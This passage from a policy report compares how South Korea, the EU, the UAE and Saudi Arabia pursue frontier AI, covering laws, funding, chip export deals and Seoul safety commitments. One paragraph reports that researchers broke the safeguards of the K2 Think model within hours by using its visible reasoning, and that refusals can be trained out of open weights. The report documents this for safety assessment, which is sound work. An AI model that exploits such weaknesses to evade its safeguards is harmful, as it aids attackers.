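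The ministry is drafting its own revision of the Act. A group of about 50 academics, company representatives and civil society members has reviewed the Act since March, and in September a smaller team began turning the group's conclusions into legal text. In November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence, which the Act does not cover (김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*). Amendments could therefore include the opposition's proposal on dangerous models, the industry's requests, or both.

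### Did safety count in the contest?

The ministry published no separate safety score in August. The closest it came was saying that LG's model did well on reliability and risk management. Han and Kim add that the model ranked ninth in the world at avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts. Inventing fewer facts makes a model more useful, but the ranking doesn't measure whether it would help an attacker break into a power station.

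The expert reviewers may have given some credit for safety within their 35 points, and LG had the highest expert score. But the best and worst teams' expert scores were only 2.4 points apart, so safety cannot have counted for much there. NIA's benchmark, which it kept confidential, may also have had a safety component. The January round removed Naver, one of the few South Korean companies with a published frontier safety framework.

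The terms Ryu set out in October for the new project cover chips, data, private money and a performance target. They include no safety condition, though the ministry had not yet settled the criteria for applicants. Bae says the country needs a frontier model partly to respond to cyberattacks. A model good enough for that would also be good at finding weaknesses to attack, which makes the missing safety condition more serious.

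The Act provides for a national AI Safety Research Institute to evaluate models, but the country has published little testing so far. In December 2025 the ministry released its first safety evaluation of a model, the internet company Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that it scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. Both of those models dated from 2024 and were far from the frontier by the time of the evaluation, so the comparison is little evidence of how Kanana would do against current models. Kakao was also not one of the contest's teams. The evaluation did give officials practice with their own testing tools, which was part of its purpose.

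### A ministry that funds, regulates and buys shares

The same officials are now responsible for the project's success and for any penalty it might face. NIA is a small-scale example. It ran the benchmark that helped decide the contest, and *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reports that NIA also does the staff work on revising the Act.

The shareholding would worsen this conflict. If tests showed that the new model gave dangerous help with hacking, the ministry would have to delay a product in which the state had a financial stake. Bae has also said that the project's failure could affect the whole economy. In the nuclear industry, a separate regulator did not find the forged certificates, so moving AI regulation out of the ministry would not be enough unless the new regulator ran its own tests.

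Funding gives the ministry one advantage over an ordinary regulator. A company that ignores the Act risks a fine of 30 million won, while a contest team that breaks the ministry's conditions can lose chips that cost 40 billion won to rent. Officials have already enforced a condition unrelated to performance by removing Naver over the origin of some of its weights. They could also remove teams that fail a safety test, and an outside tester such as Britain's AI Security Institute could run the test so that the ministry did not have to evaluate its own project.

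The grace period can end as early as 22 January 2027. The ministry plans to choose who gets the frontier funding a few weeks later, so it will have to decide whether to start enforcing the Act at about the time the state buys its shares.

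## The European Union: Mistral, public computing centres and a postponed AI Act

South Korea passed its AI law and launched its model contest within a few months of each other, while the European Union started with its law. The AI Act, the strictest general AI law in any large economy, came into force in August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced only in February 2025 that it would help pay for computing centres big enough to train frontier models. By then European companies were complaining that the Act held them back, and in 2026 the EU postponed part of it.

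### Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models. It releases many of them with open weights and earns money from companies and governments that want to run AI on machines they control. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, this was the largest equity round by any European technology company. Public money came from Luxembourg, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission helped to create.

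Mistral's valuation still trails those of its American rivals (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*), but the gap in computing matters more. The €3 billion would cover about 12 weeks of the rent Anthropic reportedly pays xAI for one cluster. In March Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a 44-megawatt data centre south of Paris, which McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, counts among the largest AI sites in the EU. The company wants 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, enough for roughly 60,000 such chips. Leicht, who argues that middle powers cannot build frontier models, estimated that a shared laboratory would need about 3 million of them to try.

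In September Mistral listed Medium 3.5 and Small 4 as its latest general models. Technologist's *KI-Hoffnung Mistral sichert sich Rekordfinanzierung* (2026) judged that Mistral remained far behind the leading American developers despite the new funding, and McNeil wrote that it had not kept pace with China's DeepSeek either. A rough comparison is with Motif, from South Korea's contest, whose 47 on the Artificial Analysis index was the best score outside the United States and China in August. Every Mistral model therefore scored lower, although Motif had far less money.

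People who tried Motif's model also ranked it last. Mistral has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the British bank HSBC. Mistral argues that such buyers now care more about keeping control of their data and systems than about who has the most powerful model. Its position resembles that of TSMC in its early years, when it earned good revenue from second-best technology. But TSMC's customers could not buy its service from the leading chipmakers, whereas a European bank can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead of using Mistral's.

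Leicht doubts that the strategy will stay affordable. A company close behind the leaders may have to spend a fixed share of what they spend, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. For example, a follower might start out spending and earning €1 billion a year. If its costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which *A Blueprint* expects the cost of the leading training run to grow, and its revenue doubles each year, after three years it spends €13.8 billion and earns €8 billion.

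The French state has invested in Mistral, used its models in the armed forces and advocated for it in Brussels. It has set no public performance target in return. Private investors put some pressure on the company to perform because they can refuse to fund the next round. The state lacks this leverage because it has no comparable French company to back instead.

### Seven gigafactories

The Commission's own catch-up programme pays for computing and lets others choose the developers. IT Pro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that an informal first round drew 77 proposals. The formal call, for up to seven "gigafactories", opened on 30 July 2026. About €10 billion of public money is meant to attract €20 billion from private investors. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026)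 give the terms for the two sizes of site.

| | Smaller sites (up to four) | Larger sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors when complete | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Current deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

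The EU can contribute up to €1 billion in phase one and €4 billion in phase two. National governments must at least match it, which gives the €10 billion. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, because the rest depends on a long-term budget from 2028 that governments have not agreed on.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), which reviews the tender documents, explains that the EU and national governments promise to pay for computing time once a site is running, not for construction. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If a site's equipment costs €3 billion, the EU buys up to €510 million of time and the host government at least as much. The operator must borrow or raise everything else, but it can show its lenders about €1 billion of guaranteed sales.

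The computing time that governments buy will go to researchers, public authorities, start-ups and established companies in the participating countries. The operator can sell the rest to anyone. Open Future found that the tender lets large foreign cloud companies act as anchor customers, and that the services they run from the site may fall outside its sovereignty conditions. A gigafactory could therefore rent much of its first phase to Amazon or Microsoft, though bidders who rely on a few big customers must present a plan, with deadlines, for finding others. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will also be American. After the EU's trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies.

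Support therefore depends on delivering computing time, because a consortium that never finishes its site has nothing to sell. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, wrote in guidance before the call that a consortium abandoning an agreed later phase would probably face penalties or lose its contract. Under the same guidance, independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids, and national governments have no role in judging them. This removes one route to favouritism that worried South Korean lawmakers. But the terms set no target for the models, so a site earns the same whether it rents out its processors for customer-service chatbots or trains a frontier model. The terms also don't guarantee any developer a whole site, so the seven centres' 600,000 or more processors will probably serve thousands of separate projects.

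Bids for the AI gigafactories were due on 12 November. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that none had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest. National budgets were a more serious obstacle. Spain and Portugal had pledged €200 million for the first phase, but Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that they still had no agreement. On 5 November the organisers gave the smaller sites until February so that governments could finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

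Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening the gigafactories, more than three years after the Commission announced the plan. At the growth rate in *A Blueprint*, the leading training run will by then cost nearly 20 times what it cost at the time of the announcement.

### The AI Act under pressure, 2023 to 2025

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems used in areas like hiring, lending, policing and medical devices. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had almost nothing on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of these models, then usually called foundation models.

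In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against those duties. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no fines at first, and argued that the danger lay in how people used a model, not in the technology itself. Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. A few days after negotiators reached a deal in December, President Emmanuel Macron made the catch-up case against the rules for frontier models, complaining that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

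It succeeded only in part. The Act kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but reserved the heavier ones mainly for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which probably spared everything Mistral had released. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of parliament who had understood the argument for lighter rules as one for European independence. The threshold no longer protects the company, because 13,800 chips would pass 10²⁵ operations in under two weeks, assuming the same useful speed as in the South Korean estimate.

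In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to begin that August. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that there would be no pause or grace period. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August. On 19 November the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the high-risk duties.

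### What the Omnibus changed

The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
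| High-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

All developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document how the model works, though most open-weight models are exempt from this. Developers of models above the threshold, including open-weight ones, must also test for severe risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever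 is higher. South Korea's maximum fine is far smaller. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU therefore left intact the rules that bear most directly on frontier safety, and it added a ban in the same law that delayed other protections.

### Did being behind cause the delay?

The Commission's main official reason for the postponement was that technical standards were late. The Act tells the maker of a hiring system, for example, to use suitable data and to make the system accurate, without saying how accurate. European standards bodies were supposed to fill in such details by April 2025 but missed the deadline. A company that followed their standards could presume that it complied with the law. Several governments had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission was late with its own guidance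 on which systems count as high-risk. The idea of a postponement predated the companies' letter. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said a month earlier, in June 2025, that she would not rule one out if the standards were not ready.

The choice of which rules to postpone supports this explanation, because the postponed rules were the ones waiting for standards. The Commission proposed that they start once the standards were complete, with the present dates as the latest possible start, but the Parliament and national governments replaced this with fixed dates. An official who mainly wanted to help Mistral reach the frontier would have postponed the duties on general-purpose models, as the company heads had asked.

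But the late standards did not force a delay. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards bodies fail to deliver, and it chose not to. The Omnibus also included relief unrelated to standards. It extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and the Commission proposed that governments should encourage AI training for staff, where the Act had required companies to ensure it. Officials presented the package as a way to make Europe competitive, following a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. In September 2025, Draghi himself called for a pause on the high-risk rules. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said at the launch that Europe must not fall behind. The Commission seems to have delayed the rules instead of writing its own specifications because Europe was behind.

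The effect of American pressure is harder to assess. Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules in Paris in February 2025, and that August President Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. Five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked relief from steel tariffs to softer digital rules. The Commission denied that its laws were part of any trade bargain, though it would have had reason to deny this either way. American technology companies also lobbied. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory put the digital industry's annual lobbying budget in Brussels at €151 million in 2025, with American firms among the biggest spenders. The delay helps these companies, which also sell hiring and lending tools, but they would have gained more from relief from the rules for general-purpose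 models, which stayed in place.

### The case for and against the delay

If the rules had taken effect in August 2026 without standards, a small maker of hiring software would have had to guess what "representative" data meant or pay for a legal opinion, while a company the size of Microsoft could afford several. Some medical devices need approval from an outside testing body, and too few bodies were ready to give it. Companies also learn to ignore rules when nobody can follow them. The Centre for Future Generations, which wants Europe to spend heavily on AI safety science, likewise recommends simplifying digital rules while keeping their protections.

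Opponents, including more than 120 civil society groups that protested against the Omnibus, reply that people refused a job or a loan by a faulty system will have weaker protection for another 16 months. For some systems the effect will last longer, because a less obvious clause exempts those already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. A CV-sorting program launched in November 2027 may never have to comply, while one launched a month later must comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030, but private employers' systems have no such deadline. The delay also puts companies that spent money preparing on time at a disadvantage.

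Postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties does little to help the EU catch up at the frontier, because those duties apply to companies that build products for particular uses, not to training a better model. The Commission estimated that all its digital simplification would save up to €5 billion by 2029. Those savings would be spread over thousands of companies, so they would not pay for one of the larger gigafactories.

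If the EU keeps to its fixed dates, the delay will resemble the one Japan's carmakers won on nitrogen oxide limits. But the standards may be late again, and people will probably still be able to argue in 2027 that Europe is behind.

### Leicht and Caffarra

Anton Leicht thinks Europe is pursuing independence in the wrong way. In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that middle powers should buy frontier AI from American companies under long-term agreements between governments and developers, and use their own place in the supply chain as leverage. He separates three dangers. An exporter might raise its prices, which several competing suppliers would prevent. It might ration access when computing is scarce, so he recommends data centres in several countries. Or it might cut a country off altogether, so he would keep some secure domestic computing and a company like Mistral as a joint European fallback.

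He warns against expecting more of Mistral than that. A national champion fails slowly, and officials who have funded it will keep waiting for its next model and put off the import deals they need. They may also push public bodies and companies to use a worse product to keep the champion in business.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, calls this approach vassalage. She is a founder of EuroStack, which campaigns for European governments and companies to buy digital infrastructure from European suppliers. In July EuroStack (2026) published an unsigned attack on a *Foreign Policy* article that made an argument like Leicht's. EuroStack accused such writers of deepening Europe's position "as tech vassal and colony". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, argues that American companies will put their own government's wishes ahead of European law whenever the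 two conflict, whatever they promise their customers. The June 2026 order bears him out, since Anthropic objected to it but still switched its models off for everyone.

Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* agrees with Leicht, arguing that countries caught up by importing foreign technology, while Brazil, Mexico and Argentina lost decades trying to replace it. That is half right, because South Korea also protected its home market, although it required its firms to export. EuroStack's plan to direct European demand to European suppliers would protect those suppliers without requiring them to export, unless governments added that condition.

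Leicht's argument also has a gap. He describes a complete cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would destroy the exporting country's credibility, but the June cut-off was short and partial, and it did Washington little harm because its allies kept buying from American developers. Cut-offs like that could happen often, and contracts would not help much if an American export order overrides them.

The two camps agree more than their language suggests. Leicht would keep Mistral alive, and the gigafactories would give Europe some of the domestic computing he recommends. Chatham House, the British think tank, says the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader" but thinks it can still gain some autonomy by pooling resources. The camps disagree about who should get European money in the meantime, and the gigafactory tender does not settle that. European governments will be the guaranteed customers,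 while American companies will supply the chips and may rent much of the remaining capacity.

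## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: capital without chips of their own

The European Union has researchers and large corporate customers but struggles to find public money for its computing centres. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and cheap energy, but few AI researchers and no chip industry. They can build enormous data centres, but only the United States can currently supply enough advanced chips to fill them, as Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out. Washington therefore decides which companies in the Gulf get chips and on what terms.

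### Falcon, K2 and Humain's Arabic models

Abu Dhabi's government started early. Its Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released the open-weight model Falcon 40B in May 2023, and for several weeks it led the best-known public ranking of open models. Falcon 180B followed in September. A rule of thumb gives its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Falcon 180B was probably the closest any Gulf model has come to the frontier, and TII trained it on chips rented from Amazon. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from its error. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters, and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released six months before Falcon 180B, took about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly five times as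 many.

TII has since turned to small models. In January 2026 it released Falcon H1R, which has only 7 billion parameters but scored 88.1% on a mathematics test, beating larger models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. On the broader Artificial Analysis index it scored 16, behind an Alibaba model of similar size, Aigazine reports. TII also released three models specialised in Arabic that January.

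The UAE's other main developers are G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. With the American chipmaker Cerebras, they released K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2. MBZUAI (2026) calls it "fully sovereign" because the university controls and publishes everything from the training data onwards, though the hardware still depends on American companies.

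K2 Think V2 tied for first place on an index of openness, which measures how much a developer publishes, not how capable its model is. *K2 Think V2* compares the model's ability mainly with that of small and medium-sized open models. In August, every Emirati and Saudi model ranked below South Korea's Motif, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. Falcon's score of 16 comes from a January version of the index, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

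Saudi Arabia's AI developer is Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. Its ALLaM models began at the state data authority, and a version with 34 billion parameters runs an Arabic chatbot. Humain puts far more money into computing than into its models. In November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, and a few months later it invested $3 billion in xAI.

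### What Washington licenses and what it asks for

The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf in 2023, because officials feared that the chips would end up in China or that Chinese firms would use them remotely. They were especially worried about G42. According to a Financial Times report recounted in Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), a 2022 US intelligence assessment concluded that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that helped to improve Chinese missiles. G42 calls this false and defamatory.

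The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes a series of concessions that G42 has made since then.

| Date | What G42 received | What it gave or accepted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $1.5 billion from Microsoft | Removed Huawei equipment; gave Microsoft a board seat and audit rights |
| May 2025 | A provisional share of up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE | Partnership with American companies on a new campus |
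| November 2025 | Approval for up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent | Security and reporting requirements |
| February 2026 | No new approval | Agreed to let American officials monitor its computing clusters |
| July 2026 | Purchases without a licence until 6 April 2027 | Must become an American company or apply again |

The May 2025 agreement reportedly reserved only a fifth of the 500,000 chips for G42 and left most of them to American companies operating in the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said the agreement's first chips arrived in May 2026.

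The July rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies and eight American companies buy advanced chips for use in the UAE without a licence. The eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its cloud company Core42 are the only buyers whose exemption has an expiry date. The rule does not name TII or MBZUAI. They might count as government agencies, but the exemption leaves out state-owned corporations and the government's contractors and grantees. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain gets no exemption.

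Washington also wanted investment. In 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, more than the $125 billion a year that Anton Leicht estimated for a middle-power frontier project. Pledges like this usually include spending that would have happened anyway, but the comparison suggests that the UAE could pay for an attempt at the frontier and has chosen to invest in the American industry instead.

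MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing another OpenAI round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Shares earn profits but don't guarantee access to the developers' models. The June 2026 order applied equally to Anthropic's foreign investors and its other foreign users.

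### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest of its kind outside the United States. Its first gigawatt includes Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

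If the 5-gigawatt campus had the same ratio of chips to power as Mistral's French data centre, it would run about 1.6 million chips, roughly half of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. Filling it at 500,000 chips a year would take a little over three years. If its power is divided in the same proportion as the reported split of the chips, 4 of the 5 gigawatts will serve American companies.

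Very little of the UAE-US AI campus is ready. In early December 2026, builders finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the plan. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the buildings were only then entering commissioning, the testing stage before a data centre opens. Even so, 19 months from announcement to finished buildings is fast. The EU has allowed about twice as long for opening its gigafactories.

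G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January that the company's first chip deliveries would go into these 200 megawatts. The 35,000 chips Washington approved for G42 would need about 110 megawatts, just over half of that capacity. If OpenAI operates the whole cluster, even the chips G42 was allowed to buy will mostly serve an American company.

The campus is also exposed to attack. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later its armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Reuters report that planners want to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, protected by air defences and in some cases built underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved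 the new plan or what it would cost. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient of AI, and cheap energy is the Gulf's main attraction for AI companies. Air defences and underground data centres would offset some of that cost advantage.

### A foreign government as the disciplinarian

In the 1970s the South Korean government controlled the credit its firms needed and gave more to firms that exported. Gulf firms cannot do without chips, and a foreign government controls the supply. The deadline of 6 April 2027 is a clearer threat than most South Korean firms ever faced. It has a fixed date, and Washington can accept the consequences of carrying it out because eight American companies can keep buying chips for the UAE.

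The threat has worked. In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. By contrast, South Korean officials did not ask Hyundai to come under Japanese ownership in return for Mitsubishi's engines.

But Park Chung-hee's officials wanted South Korean firms that could compete with the leaders in their industries, while Washington wants G42 to keep chips away from China. G42 can do that without ever training a good model, and American officials have no reason to want an Emirati model that takes customers from OpenAI.

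The Emirati government could set its own performance test for AI developers. It funds several, so it could drop one and still have others, but it has announced no contest like South Korea's. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief, has presented AI services as a possible export business. Foreign customers would then judge G42 on price and reliability, much as they judged TSMC. But if they mainly wanted American models running in Abu Dhabi, their orders would not test the quality of Emirati models.

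Outside discipline also depends on the motives of the officials who apply it. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used that business's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Under the July rule, US officials are to review MGX's chip applications favourably. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked that the commerce secretary testify. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had already denied that the cryptocurrency deal won the UAE its chips, arguing that the United States wants to export them anyway. Nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

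### What the conditions protect

A Chinese user can get access to a chip in two ways. Someone can smuggle it out of the country, which inspectors can catch by counting chips. Or a Chinese firm can rent time on it through a front company, and catching that requires knowing who logs in and what they run. The weights of an American model stored in Abu Dhabi also need protection, because a thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere.

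G42 says its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance controls for American chips, deals with these risks. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the company's announcement of the November approval, describes the environment as approved under Commerce Department guidelines. G42 has also discussed a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its clusters to break export rules. Helberg told Congress in February that the company had agreed to build it, but in April the State Department described G42 and its partners as still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

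Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the conditions are strict. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026), the Middle East Institute, which favours the deals, urged Washington to publish the requirements. The American Security Project, which is more worried about the deals, asked for the same clarity. It also noted that the bureau that enforces export controls had lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025.

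None of the published conditions requires anyone to test a model. If G42 trained its own model on its 35,000 chips, at the useful speed assumed for the South Korean teams, it could repeat Falcon 180B's training in about a day and a half and reach 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would fall under safety duties in the EU, and probably in South Korea, if G42 sold it there. Washington would check where the chips were and who was using them. G42 could then publish the weights, as Emirati developers often do, and a Chinese laboratory could download a model that its staff could not legally have trained on the same chips.

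The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 only ten days before the July rule. It had restricted an American model because of what the model could do, but it attached no condition about model capabilities to chips that could train a similar one. Lawfare had listed misuse of advanced models among the risks of the Gulf deals. G42 has its own safety framework, but the July rule does not require the company to follow it. Washington could easily add a testing condition, because G42's approval expires and the company already expects inspections.

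The safety evidence on Emirati models is thin. AcademicJobs' *MBZUAI K2 Think V2* cites scores of 98.20% for content safety and 97.98% for truthfulness. Content safety tests mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and users who have the weights can train the refusals away. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Adversa AI got past the safeguards of the first K2 Think within hours of its release by using the reasoning the model displayed to users. Refusal scores also do not measure how much a model could help a capable attacker.

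### Lasting access, or hosting without capability?

Supporters of the deals think the Gulf states are making themselves too useful to cut off. Bhakta (2026) reports that Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said they were offering capital and energy to become indispensable partners. The July rule supports this view. During the war with Iran, the UAE asked for better treatment, and Washington moved it from an export category that includes China to one that includes India and South Korea. Building and running large data centres also teaches skills that few countries have.

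Critics in the United States think Washington gave too much away. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received for relaxing the controls. Critics who take the middle powers' side worry that the Gulf states did not get enough. Chatham House counts foreign-built data centres as only a partial gain in sovereignty and notes that Stargate UAE depends on Nvidia and OpenAI. Woodward and Rogoyski think small states can control how they run AI models, even though they cannot train frontier ones. An OpenAI cluster in Abu Dhabi does not give the UAE that control, because Washington could order OpenAI to cut off Emirati users even if their requests ran on local machines.

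Saudi Arabia has used foreign companies to build a national industry before. American oil companies won a concession there in 1933 and trained Saudi engineers over the following decades. The government then bought a quarter of their joint company, Aramco, in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980. The companies could not take the wells and pipelines away once they were built, so the government's bargaining position improved each year. Oil stays in the ground and a pipeline lasts for decades, but an AI chip is out of date within a few years, and a government that seized a data centre would soon need replacements from the country it had offended. G42 is also considering the reverse of what Saudi Arabia did, selling control to Americans to secure its supply of chips.

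## The Seoul safety commitments, and AI law in Britain and Japan

Washington's chip conditions do not require G42 to test its models, but the company had already promised to do so. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that G42 and 15 other developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Six of the 16 came from middle powers: G42 and TII from Abu Dhabi, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. The other signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu. Comparing the two groups' records since then helps to show which failings come from being behind and which the whole industry shares.

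### What the companies promised

Each company was to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, the levels of risk that the company would treat as intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments.

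Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. It would test each new model for that ability before release and add safeguards to any model that had it. If no safeguard worked, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The Seoul commitments make no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. But companies could change their approach if they gave their reasons publicly, and no one could penalise them for breaking the promise.

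The text also covers only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. None of the six middle-power companies has released such a model since signing, so they can argue that the testing promises have never applied to them. That argument is a weaker excuse for a missing framework, because the promise to produce one applied to the company itself and had a deadline.

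### Three frameworks from six companies

| Company | Framework | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | Summer 2024 | Misuse and loss of human control, with regular reassessment |
| G42 | February 2025 | Thresholds for help with biological weapons and for hacking |
| Cohere | February 2025 | How likely and how serious various harms are in business use |
| Samsung | February 2025 | AI that runs on the company's own devices |
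| Mistral | None by June 2026 | |
| TII | None by December 2025 | |

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of these documents. A month after the deadline, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral and TII among the signatories without one, and it still did in December 2025. METR does not count Samsung's document as a full framework for severe risks.

TII belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, which could have told it to publish. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, TII's chief executive said the institute was committed to making its language models open source. An open-weight developer needs thresholds more than most developers do, because it cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

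Mistral missed the deadline for its safety framework, which fell at a summit in Paris. The French state invests in the company and could have made a framework a condition of its investment. Mistral's leaders do not seem to regard the framework as an obligation they will meet once they have caught up. In September 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American safety debate a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

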